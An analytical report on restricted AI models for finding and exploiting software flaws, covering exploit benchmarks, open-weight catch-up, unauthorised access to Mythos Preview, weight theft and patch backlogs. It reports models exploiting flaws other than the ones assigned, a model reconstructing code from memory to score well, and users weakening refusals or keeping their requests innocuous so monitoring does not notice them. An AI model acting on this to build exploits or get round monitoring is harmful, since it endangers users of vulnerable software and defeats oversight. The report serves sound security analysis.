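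Knowing only that a flaw exists is almost useless for the Linux kernel, because everyone already assumes the kernel has flaws. It is more useful for a small library that people believed was sound. Knowing what kind of mistake to look for, or which file contains it, shortens the search in any program. With full details, an attacker can skip the search and look for victims. After a remotely exploitable kernel flaw became public in October 2026, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins saw what looked like people scanning the internet specifically for machines that had it.

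Finders who want credit, or want to show that a large claim is true, risk helping attackers if they describe the flaws, but nobody can check a bare claim to have found thousands of them. Anthropic partly solves this problem by publishing hashes, a technique called a commitment. For each finding, the company writes a document that includes the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description and the steps for reproducing it. It then runs the document through SHA-3-512, a standard public procedure that turns any text into a string of 512 bits, and publishes that string, the hash.

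Changing one character of the document would produce a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to find two documents with the same hash. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. If they match, Anthropic wrote the document before it published the hash and has not changed it since. Because even a stray space would change the hash, the document's layout follows strict rules, down to the order of the entries and the absence of spaces between them.

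A hash hides a document only if nobody can guess its contents. If Anthropic had hashed just the name of a program and a type of flaw, an attacker could hash every likely combination to find the match. The full documents are far too detailed to guess this way, and they also contain a second hash, computed from the file that demonstrates the flaw.

Until a maker receives a report, Anthropic's public list shows outsiders only a hash and a date. The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November, up from 1,611 when Anthropic first published it in May. An attacker can learn from it that Anthropic knows of many flaws in open-source software, but not which programs to search. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so outsiders can be sure only that the hashed document existed when someone first saw the hash online.

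A hash also doesn't prove that a flaw is real, or that it is different from the flaw behind another hash. Two reports that describe the same bug in different words have unrelated hashes, so no outsider could have spotted the duplicates that Anthropic removed in November.

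## How soon other tools can do the same work

Restricting a model protects people only while attackers lack anything as good. An attacker could get an equivalent from a rival company or by downloading an open-weight model. Other tools could match Mythos Preview at finding flaws months before they match it at exploiting them, since Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them.

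### Finding flaws

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE tested eight other models on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight detected the flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system related to OpenBSD. One of them had 3.6 billion parameters active at a time, which is tiny by current standards. Results on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw were mixed. Vidoc, another security firm, also reproduced some of Anthropic's findings with publicly available models. If small models can find the same flaws as Mythos, restricting Mythos does very little to keep those flaws hidden.

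The main objection is that AISLE gave the models the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole operating systems. Suppose Cabinet, the invented document server, consists of 10,000 functions (small units of code), one of which contains the faulty access check. A small model detects the mistake whenever it reads that function, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. A tester who shows it only the faulty function would see a perfect score, while a thief who runs it over the whole program would have to sort through about 500 false findings to identify the real one. Some flaws can also be found only by comparing two distant parts of a program, and a tester who supplies the right excerpt has already made that connection.

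Scores on CyberGym, a common benchmark for this ability, have a similar limitation. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes CyberGym as 1,507 known flaws from 188 projects, on which a model succeeds mainly by producing an input that crashes the program. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's figures of 84.5% for its open-weight GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. But models can be given more or less help on this benchmark, and the same model does about five times better with the most context, according to *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026), an analysis on an Italian site. The close scores therefore show that GLM-5.3 can confirm a flaw it has been pointed towards about as well as Mythos 5 can, but not that it can search for flaws equally well.

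Some tests do make the model search for flaws. In the Fider test described earlier, two open-weight models outdid Opus 4.8. One of them, GLM-5.2, scored about 39% in Semgrep's test, against 32 to 37% for Claude Code, Anthropic's public programming tool. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported these figures under a headline announcing that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos, but Semgrep had compared it with Claude Code. Both tests used small samples of ordinary web flaws. Z.ai's own search was much broader. The news site My Big Plunge reported that the company and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, after experts had screened the results and removed duplicates. They rated 1,097 of the flaws medium or high in severity.

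Memory can inflate such results, because a model that remembers the original code can notice what someone has changed. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Sometimes this gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Memory can't reveal a flaw like OpenBSD's this way, because the flaw had been in the code since the developers wrote the feature and there was never a sound version to remember. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects their scores too.

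Publicly available tools can find a large share of the flaws that restricted models find, especially in popular open-source code. The strongest models still find some flaws that others miss, as GPT-6 Cyber showed when it found 81 in Firefox.

### Building exploits

Many of the tests companies used in April could not distinguish between the models that were best at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that month, both scored close to the maximum on several of them. Two harder benchmarks appeared in May.

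Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' scripts in Chrome and several other browsers. The model gets the vulnerable program and the patch that fixed it, so the benchmark measures work on N-days. It has 300 turns to work through 16 abilities, grouped into five tiers of increasing difficulty. In the lowest tier, it only has to reach the faulty code. In the second, it must trigger the flaw, so that the old version misbehaves and the repaired one does not. The third requires control over some of the program's memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from a flaw. In the fourth, the model must get past the sandbox, and in the fifth, it must take over the program and run its own code.

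A program awards the points, without a human or AI judge. To check that an exploit can read protected memory, for example, the program hides a random number there and tests whether the exploit can retrieve it. The program changes the secrets each time, and a model gets credit only if its exploit works in all three rounds. Partial scores show where a model got stuck, which a pass-or-fail grade would not.

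Lee and Brumley tested nine models, and all reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw. Four rarely got further than triggering the flaw. Four others, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gained some control inside the sandbox but hardly ever got out. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on 21 flaws and ran its own code on 18. No public model did so in the same set-up, though GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own programming tool. Cheng and colleagues later raised Mythos Preview's count of full control from 18 to 21 of the 41 flaws by adding runs in which the testing software prompted it to keep going. Bugcrowd, the bug-reporting company where Brumley also works, later credited GPT-5.5 with full control on two flaws.

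A model that cannot get past the sandbox produces almost no complete exploits, however good it is at the earlier steps, but once it can, it usually completes the attack. A modest improvement in training could therefore take a model from almost no exploits to many, so extending a steady trend is a risky way to predict when other tools will be able to do the same work.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, covered a wider range of software, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. To succeed it must retrieve a secret that only someone with forbidden privileges could read, and an AI judge then checks that it used the flaw it was given. With two hours for each task and standard defences switched off, the models produced these numbers of working exploits:

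| Model | Working exploits | Still working with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 came much closer to Mythos Preview here than on ExploitBench, and it did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 exploits against 12. Both models often broke in through a different flaw from the one they had been given, GPT-5.5 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times. The other flaw was usually close by, but in a few cases the model rejected the original as useless and searched the program for a new one. So a public model was already both finding and exploiting flaws in the spring.

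Ordinary customers could not have repeated these results, because Wang and colleagues had special access with the usual safeguards removed. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts. Anthropic's public models have a similar limit. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as the weaker Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because it hands those requests to Opus 4.8. The head start over rival companies was only a few weeks, but the rivals' safeguards kept attackers from benefiting much. Open-weight models are the bigger threat to the head start, because their users can remove the safeguards.

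### How far behind open-weight models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching an open-weight model to a closed model that performs similarly and comparing their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gave the simulation result less weight because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

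Other estimates are similar. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also matched the model to Opus 4.6. *Import AI 452*, a Jack Clark newsletter reposted by 4o4 AI, cites a study that put the earlier GLM-5 at 5.7 months behind. But all these estimates compare against models older than Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

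For a few weeks, it looked as if other tools might not be able to do the same work. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, was better than GLM-5.2. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model could not exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own code, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack once in ten attempts.

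Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights on 25 August, according to noze. The table gives each model's score on ExploitBench, the share of available points it earned across all the flaws. The government testers switched off the closed models' external safeguards.

| Model | Availability in 2026 | Government tests | Z.ai's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Restricted, from 7 April | 57.2% | – |
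| GPT-5.5 | Public with safeguards, from April | 40.7% | – |
| Mythos 5 | Restricted, from 9 June | – | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights, from 16 June | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Public, from 16 July | 32% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights, from 25 August | – | 54.4% |

Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 is close to the government's, which is a reason to trust its score for GLM-5.3. In ten weeks, Z.ai more than doubled its score and almost reached the level of Mythos Preview, without building a new model from scratch. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai also reports that the model's cyber ability developed faster than it had expected.

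Anthropic's own tests confirmed the result. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. These figures count attempts, so they are not comparable with the 21 of 41 flaws above. Anthropic sells competing models and has a commercial reason to call an open-weight rival dangerous, but its evidence also implied that its own lead had nearly gone. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. Attackers may not need to do this, because the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that Irregular's testers gave it.

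GLM-5.3 is further behind in long attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, which involve planning an attack across several machines and recovering from failed steps. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed nine of ten and twelve of twelve in separate tests. GLM-5.3 could therefore help an attacker with an exploit nearly as well as Mythos Preview could, but the attacker would have to do more of the remaining work.

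The non-profit research organisation Epoch AI gave the clearest demonstration in the autumn. According to the Russian report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the researchers told GLM-5.3 which version of Firefox to attack and let it read the public code changes that developers had made since that version. The model identified the security fixes itself and built an exploit that could read any file on a victim's computer when the victim opened a web page. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, at a cost of about $1,000.

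To escape the browser's sandbox, GLM-5.3 used an unpublished flaw rather than an N-day, and it rediscovered that flaw in every run. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with Mythos Preview since the spring, so GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had found a serious flaw that the restricted model had missed or that developers had added later. For comparison, Anthropic had spent about $4,000 on several hundred runs with Opus 4.6 to get its two Firefox exploits.

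The same approach failed on Chrome after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. Yet in one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a Chrome exploit for $20.40 in model use and 20 minutes of human attention. The difference is that Anthropic's researchers had told GLM-5.3-Flash which two known flaws to combine, while the model in Epoch AI's attempt had to choose for itself how to attack Chrome.

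### What scaffolding adds

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, or harness, the ordinary software that controls what the model reads, runs the tools it calls, checks its answers and restarts it after a failure. In Lee and Brumley's tests, using OpenAI's programming tool let GPT-5.5 complete an exploit that it could not complete in the standard set-up, and cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10. A scaffold that helps one model may not help another. With reminders to keep going, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16.

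Scaffolding helps most with finding flaws, because it can do much of what AISLE's testers did by hand. It splits the program into pieces, gives each piece to a cheap model, tries to trigger every suspected flaw and discards those it can't trigger, so the thief with 500 false alarms in Cabinet no longer has to read them. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder programs but that a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, which built almost no exploits on either of the May benchmarks, matched Opus at finding flaws.

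An attacker can also make up for a cheap model's low success rate by running it more times. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the cheaper model succeeded in only 3% of runs, 50 independent runs would give the attacker about a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) for about $60. This works if the scaffold can detect success automatically, which is easy with an exploit because the scaffold only has to check whether it opened the file.

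Repetition doesn't help, however, when a model has almost no chance of succeeding on each try. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 six hours for each ExploitGym task. It reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no progress, whereas Mythos Preview was still adding exploits at the end. Epoch AI spent $100,000 on Chrome without success, perhaps for the same reason. Scaffolding therefore makes a nearly capable model useful to attackers sooner, but it can't replace the training that makes the model nearly capable.

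A company that restricts its model cannot control other people's scaffolds, which are ordinary programs that attackers can write, copy and improve without access to any restricted system. As scaffolds improve, a model that looked harmless when its developer released the weights may become more useful months later, even though the model itself has not changed.

### The length of the head start

Mythos Preview's head start in finding flaws was short, and in some cases did not exist. In April, small public models could recognise the FreeBSD flaw when shown the right code. GLM-5.2, which outperformed Claude Code in Semgrep's test, was free to download by 16 June, ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The head start may have lasted longer for the subtlest flaws, since other leading models still missed some bugs that Mythos found.

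For building exploits, the period from the announcement on 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August was 20 weeks. That is six weeks less than Logan Graham's shortest estimate of six months, but within AISI's range of four to seven months. The period would be longer if it ended only when a model also matched Mythos Preview at long attacks. But an attacker who already knows how to move through a network needs only the exploit.

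The earlier rough calculation allowed 135 days from report to installation. By that estimate, a flaw had to be reported to the software's maker by 12 April, five days after the announcement, for the fix to be installed everywhere by 25 August. If the maker patched in two weeks instead of 90 days, the deadline was 27 June. Partners who joined Project Glasswing in June had at best a few weeks to report flaws in time for users to install the patches.

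Each new restricted model begins another head start. Mythos 5 was still well ahead when GLM-5.3's weights came out 11 weeks after it. By Z.ai's figures, adjusted for the models' different speeds, Mythos 5 built 181 exploits on ExploitGym in the time GLM-5.3 took to build 105. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one will match Mythos 5 by early January 2027.

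## Whether a restricted tool stays restricted

GLM-5.3 ended most of Mythos Preview's head start without anyone breaking into Anthropic. A head start can end sooner if outsiders get hold of the restricted tool itself. Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before AI companies did, and the best-documented case is the loss of a US National Security Agency (NSA) exploit.

### An exploit the NSA could not keep

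The exploit, EternalBlue, attacked a flaw in Windows. At first it crashed so many target computers that staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, and they needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a May 2017 Washington Post investigation, says the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. Former employees, speaking anonymously, called the resulting intelligence "unreal" and said some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

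Officials call the reasoning behind such choices "nobody but us", or NOBUS. If an agency believes that no adversary could find or use a flaw, it can keep the flaw secret and spy through it at little risk to its own country. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that only someone with acres of supercomputers could use. EternalBlue fitted the idea poorly because it ran on ordinary computers. It was safe to keep only while nobody else found the flaw or stole the exploit, and no target noticed an attack and copied the method. One former employee said that if a target had done so, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

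For years the NSA alone decided which flaws to report. In spring 2014 the National Security Council began a review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, that also involved the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. The White House published the process's rules in November 2017. Officials weigh a flaw's value for spying against the harm it could do if others found it. Each year they must reconsider any flaw they have kept secret.

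Keith Alexander, another former NSA director, said the agency reported about 90% of the flaws it discovered. That figure doesn't show how dangerous the other 10% were. A flaw in widely used software gives spies more targets, as the former White House official Samir Jain pointed out, but it also endangers more people. The flaws an agency most wants to keep are therefore often the ones that would do the most damage if they leaked.

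Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argues that the agency used the review for EternalBlue only once it could no longer prevent a leak. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a first set of NSA tools, which attacked equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet (Fortune, 2016). Obama administration officials decided that the tools had lost much of their intelligence value and that the NSA should warn the affected makers. After learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, the agency told Microsoft about the flaw.

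In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine, and disrupted British hospitals, Brazilian tax offices and the Russian Interior Ministry.

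Computers with the March patch were safe from EternalBlue. The victims either had not installed the patch in the two months since its release or were running old versions of Windows, such as XP, for which Microsoft released a public patch only after the attack began. WannaCry mostly missed American systems. The US military and many other institutions had replaced or updated their most vulnerable software during the years the NSA was using the exploit. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who later saw people scanning for the 2026 kernel flaw, stopped much of the spread within hours by registering a web address that WannaCry checked before it ran.

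The NSA had warned Microsoft but not the public. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the disclosure process had worked, except that no senior official told the world how serious the flaw was. A public warning might have drawn other attackers to the patch, but keeping quiet didn't protect users from the thieves, who already had a finished exploit.

The Conversation argues that if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, many more people would have updated in time. An earlier patch would also have exposed the flaw sooner, and some machines would still have been unpatched. But attackers would then have had to write their own exploit, whereas the Shadow Brokers gave them one that even a novice could use.

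Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. A stolen exploit differs from a stolen missile in two ways. Copying an exploit leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft, whereas a military would notice missing missiles. The software's maker can also disarm a stolen exploit by patching the flaw, at least on machines that install the patch.

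The case also shows that a low rate of rediscovery does not make an exploit safe, because someone can still steal it. It remains unclear how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Former officials said the tools were identical to ones that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home over the years, but his arrest did not settle the question.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). At least one member worked for an Anthropic contractor.

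Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that vendor or affected its core systems. In June, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* that the company had not publicly explained how it resolved the incident.

The group reportedly used Mythos regularly, but not for hacking. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group's members kept to simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid Anthropic's attention. The public evidence for this comes from Bloomberg's source and the group itself. Anthropic's records could confirm or contradict it.

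Anthropic cut the group off quickly once it learned of the access, but it had not noticed for about two weeks. Requests to build websites would not have triggered monitoring designed to catch hacking. An intruder seeking exploits might also have gone unnoticed while using a Glasswing partner's account, because the partner would be making the same kind of requests.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, and that each company Anthropic added made a leak more likely. He also inferred that China already had access, since an online forum had managed to get it. He gave no evidence for this, and the forum had the advantage of a member who worked at the contractor,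 though a government could try to gain the same advantage. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors about people who apply for jobs under false identities and about outsiders who pressure its employees.

### What a developer can take back

A restricted model can escape its limits in at least four ways, and they differ in how much control the developer can recover.

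| Route | What the outsider gets | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by an approved user | Use of the hosted model | Close the account, but not erase what the user learned |
| Stolen credentials | Use of the hosted model | Cancel the credentials, but not erase what the thief learned |
| Stolen weights | The model itself | Nothing to the copy |
| Copying through outputs | A model trained to imitate the original | Stop further collection, but not recall answers already collected |

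The June suspension showed how fast a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Late that evening, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported. Anthropic therefore depends partly on the companies that host its models, but it could still withdraw two models from every customer within about a day.

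Nobody can do the same with stolen weights, which the thief can run and modify as freely as those of an open-weight model. A government that stole them would have good reason to use them secretly, as the NSA used EternalBlue, so the developer might never learn of the theft.

The security of the weights was in doubt in December 2026. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level security scale. At that level a company can withstand conventional attacks but is vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the Financial Times relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify the rating. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security,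 gave the same assessment on the record.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers. The company maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level. Rosen's remedies included cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting which employees can see sensitive information, both of which would slow the development of new models.

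If these assessments are right, restricting a model protects better against criminals than against states. A ransomware gang probably can't steal the weights and has to wait for an open-weight equivalent, but a capable intelligence service may be able to steal them.

In October, outsiders reached some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through another company's business software, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). Anthropic said they did not reach model weights, source code or users' messages, and it closed the access the same day. The company's weaker systems can therefore fail without exposing the model, but the intrusion doesn't show how well the weights are protected against someone trying to steal them.

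A rival can copy a model without breaking in through distillation, which means sending the model large numbers of requests and training its own model on the answers. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. The finding was about AI models generally, not exploit-building in particular.

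Restriction probably helps more against distillation than against theft of the weights. Few people can collect the exploits a restricted model writes, since Fable 5's classifiers withhold them from the public. But any customer can get Fable 5's answers to ordinary programming questions, and a rival model that learns to program better from those answers may also get better at finding and exploiting flaws.

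### More partners, more exposure

A new partner can repair software that nobody else was checking, but it also adds employees, contractors and accounts through which access could leak. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 50 organisations would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. It would be about 87% with 200 organisations, roughly the number that had Mythos Preview by June, and nearly 100% with the 2,000 or so that OpenAI had approved for Daybreak by September.

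The calculation treats all partners alike, but a small hospital may guard its accounts less well than Microsoft does. Partners also add different amounts of protection. Anthropic started with the companies whose software the most people depend on, so a later partner will usually protect fewer people, unless it knows a kind of system that earlier partners do not.

A developer that gives many partners access has to plan for that access to leak and limit what each partner can do. It could, for example, let each account search only code that the account holder maintains. An intruder who took over a hospital's account could then look for flaws in the hospital's scheduling software but not in Windows. This limit would not suit a security firm, which needs to examine many other people's programs.

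Adding partners raises the risk to the weights much less, because partners use the model on computers that Anthropic or its cloud providers run. That risk depends mainly on those companies' own security.

### Is a leaked model worse than a leaked exploit?

EternalBlue exploited one flaw, and Microsoft's patch made it useless on every machine that installed it, whereas a model can look for another flaw after each repair. However, a developer can cut off an intruder who is using a model on its servers, while the NSA could not switch off the Shadow Brokers' copy of EternalBlue.

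The developer may also be able to limit the damage from what the intruder has already learned. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen account to find the faulty line in Cabinet, the invented document server. If the developer keeps records, its staff can see which program the intruder searched and warn Cabinet's maker that day, much as the NSA warned Microsoft. The maker would then know which flaw to fix first.

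The number of such warnings could be large. The first Glasswing partners, about 50 organisations, found over ten thousand serious flaws in a month, or about 100 each every two weeks. An intruder who worked at one partner's pace for the roughly two weeks that the forum group had access would leave makers with about 100 urgent repairs, and each repair would have to reach users before an attack.

This remedy requires records, and some customers do not want AI companies to keep what they send. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported in September that Anthropic had introduced a system that automatically monitors for misuse without keeping any of the customer's data. The system might detect an intruder in time to close the account, but without stored conversations it would be harder to learn which flaws the intruder had found.

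Brief unauthorized access to a hosted model is less dangerous in some respects than a leaked exploit for an unpatched flaw. Stolen weights are worse than either, because the thief can keep searching for flaws unobserved. But the weights become less valuable as other tools improve. Someone who stole Mythos Preview's weights in April would have lost most of the advantage when GLM-5.3 came out 20 weeks later.

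## Whether the flaws are fixed in the time gained

Defenders had Mythos Preview for 20 weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. That time helped only where software makers wrote patches and users installed them. The fullest public record of patching comes from Anthropic's scans of open-source software.

### From candidates to patches

The scans produce candidates, which are suspected flaws that no person has checked. Anthropic's outside security firms check them, and Anthropic reports the confirmed flaws to the project's maintainers. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked candidates, and Anthropic sends those directly.

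On 22 May Anthropic had 23,019 candidate flaws and estimated that 6,202 were serious, meaning of high or critical severity. By 2 November it had 37,966 candidates. The May column below covers only the serious flaws, for which Anthropic gave the number patched.

| Stage | 22 May, serious flaws | 2 November, all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
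| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, checked or not | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, though the second figure includes minor flaws, which they may treat as less urgent. Most candidate flaws had not reached a maintainer, and by November people had checked only 17% of them. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 1,862. The backlog is smaller than the remaining 4,147 because the confirmed total includes bugs that others had already reported.

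Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for the security firm VulnCheck, called this a "staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of hashes and later details. That was 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates over the same period.

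The figure of 15 is probably much too low. Two months earlier, Garrity (2026) had himself noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The dashboard total then rose by 208 to 629. Garrity suspected careless record-keeping, possibly by an AI. Anthropic may also update individual entries later than its totals. VulnCheck's own search of public records found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is an undercount.

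Garrity also misread the rise in duplicates from two to 1,670 as proof that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic holds them unreported. Anthropic labels a bug a duplicate when it matches another of its own findings. Better evidence for his point is that 18 of the flaws whose details Anthropic had published by September already had patches when Anthropic reported them.

His criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. He also wondered how the share of checked findings that proved real could rise to 94.2% while so many turned out to be duplicates. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so the percentage measures how often Claude is right about a bug, not how often its report helps anyone.

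Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in their 90 days, some fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. The first reason explains less by November. Garrity's September figures imply that Anthropic had reported about 2,300 flaws by that month, so more than half of the 5,087 reported by November were probably still within the 90 days. But even if all 629 patches were for the older flaws, maintainers had fixed only about 27% of those.

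### What partners fixed in their own code

The ledger leaves out what Project Glasswing's partners find in their own products, where repairs have gone much faster. Mozilla made 271 fixes in Firefox 150, after 22 in Firefox 148, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", as TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported. Mozilla employs the people who write Firefox, decides when to release it and can update users' copies automatically, a combination few open-source projects have.

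Other companies also reported progress in Anthropic's May update. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, had a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. But Anthropic gave no total for how many of their ten thousand serious flaws the partners had fixed, so outsiders can't tell whether Mozilla is typical.

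One comparison suggests that repairs depend more on who owns the code than on which model searches it. Business customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, so a lack of better models had not been holding up their repairs. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies repairing their own code, whereas most open-source repairs depend on volunteers who receive reports from strangers.

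### Why fixing is slower than finding

The curl project, which is well run, shows how the time gained is used. Curl is a free program and library for transferring data, with over twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but the access never arrived. Someone else ran the model on curl and sent him the results, which he described in his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

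The Mythos report listed five "confirmed" flaws in about 178,000 lines of curl's code. After several hours' work, curl's security team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real but minor security flaw. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, though he said it might do better on other software. Mythos found fewer bugs partly because the earlier tools had already caught the easier ones.

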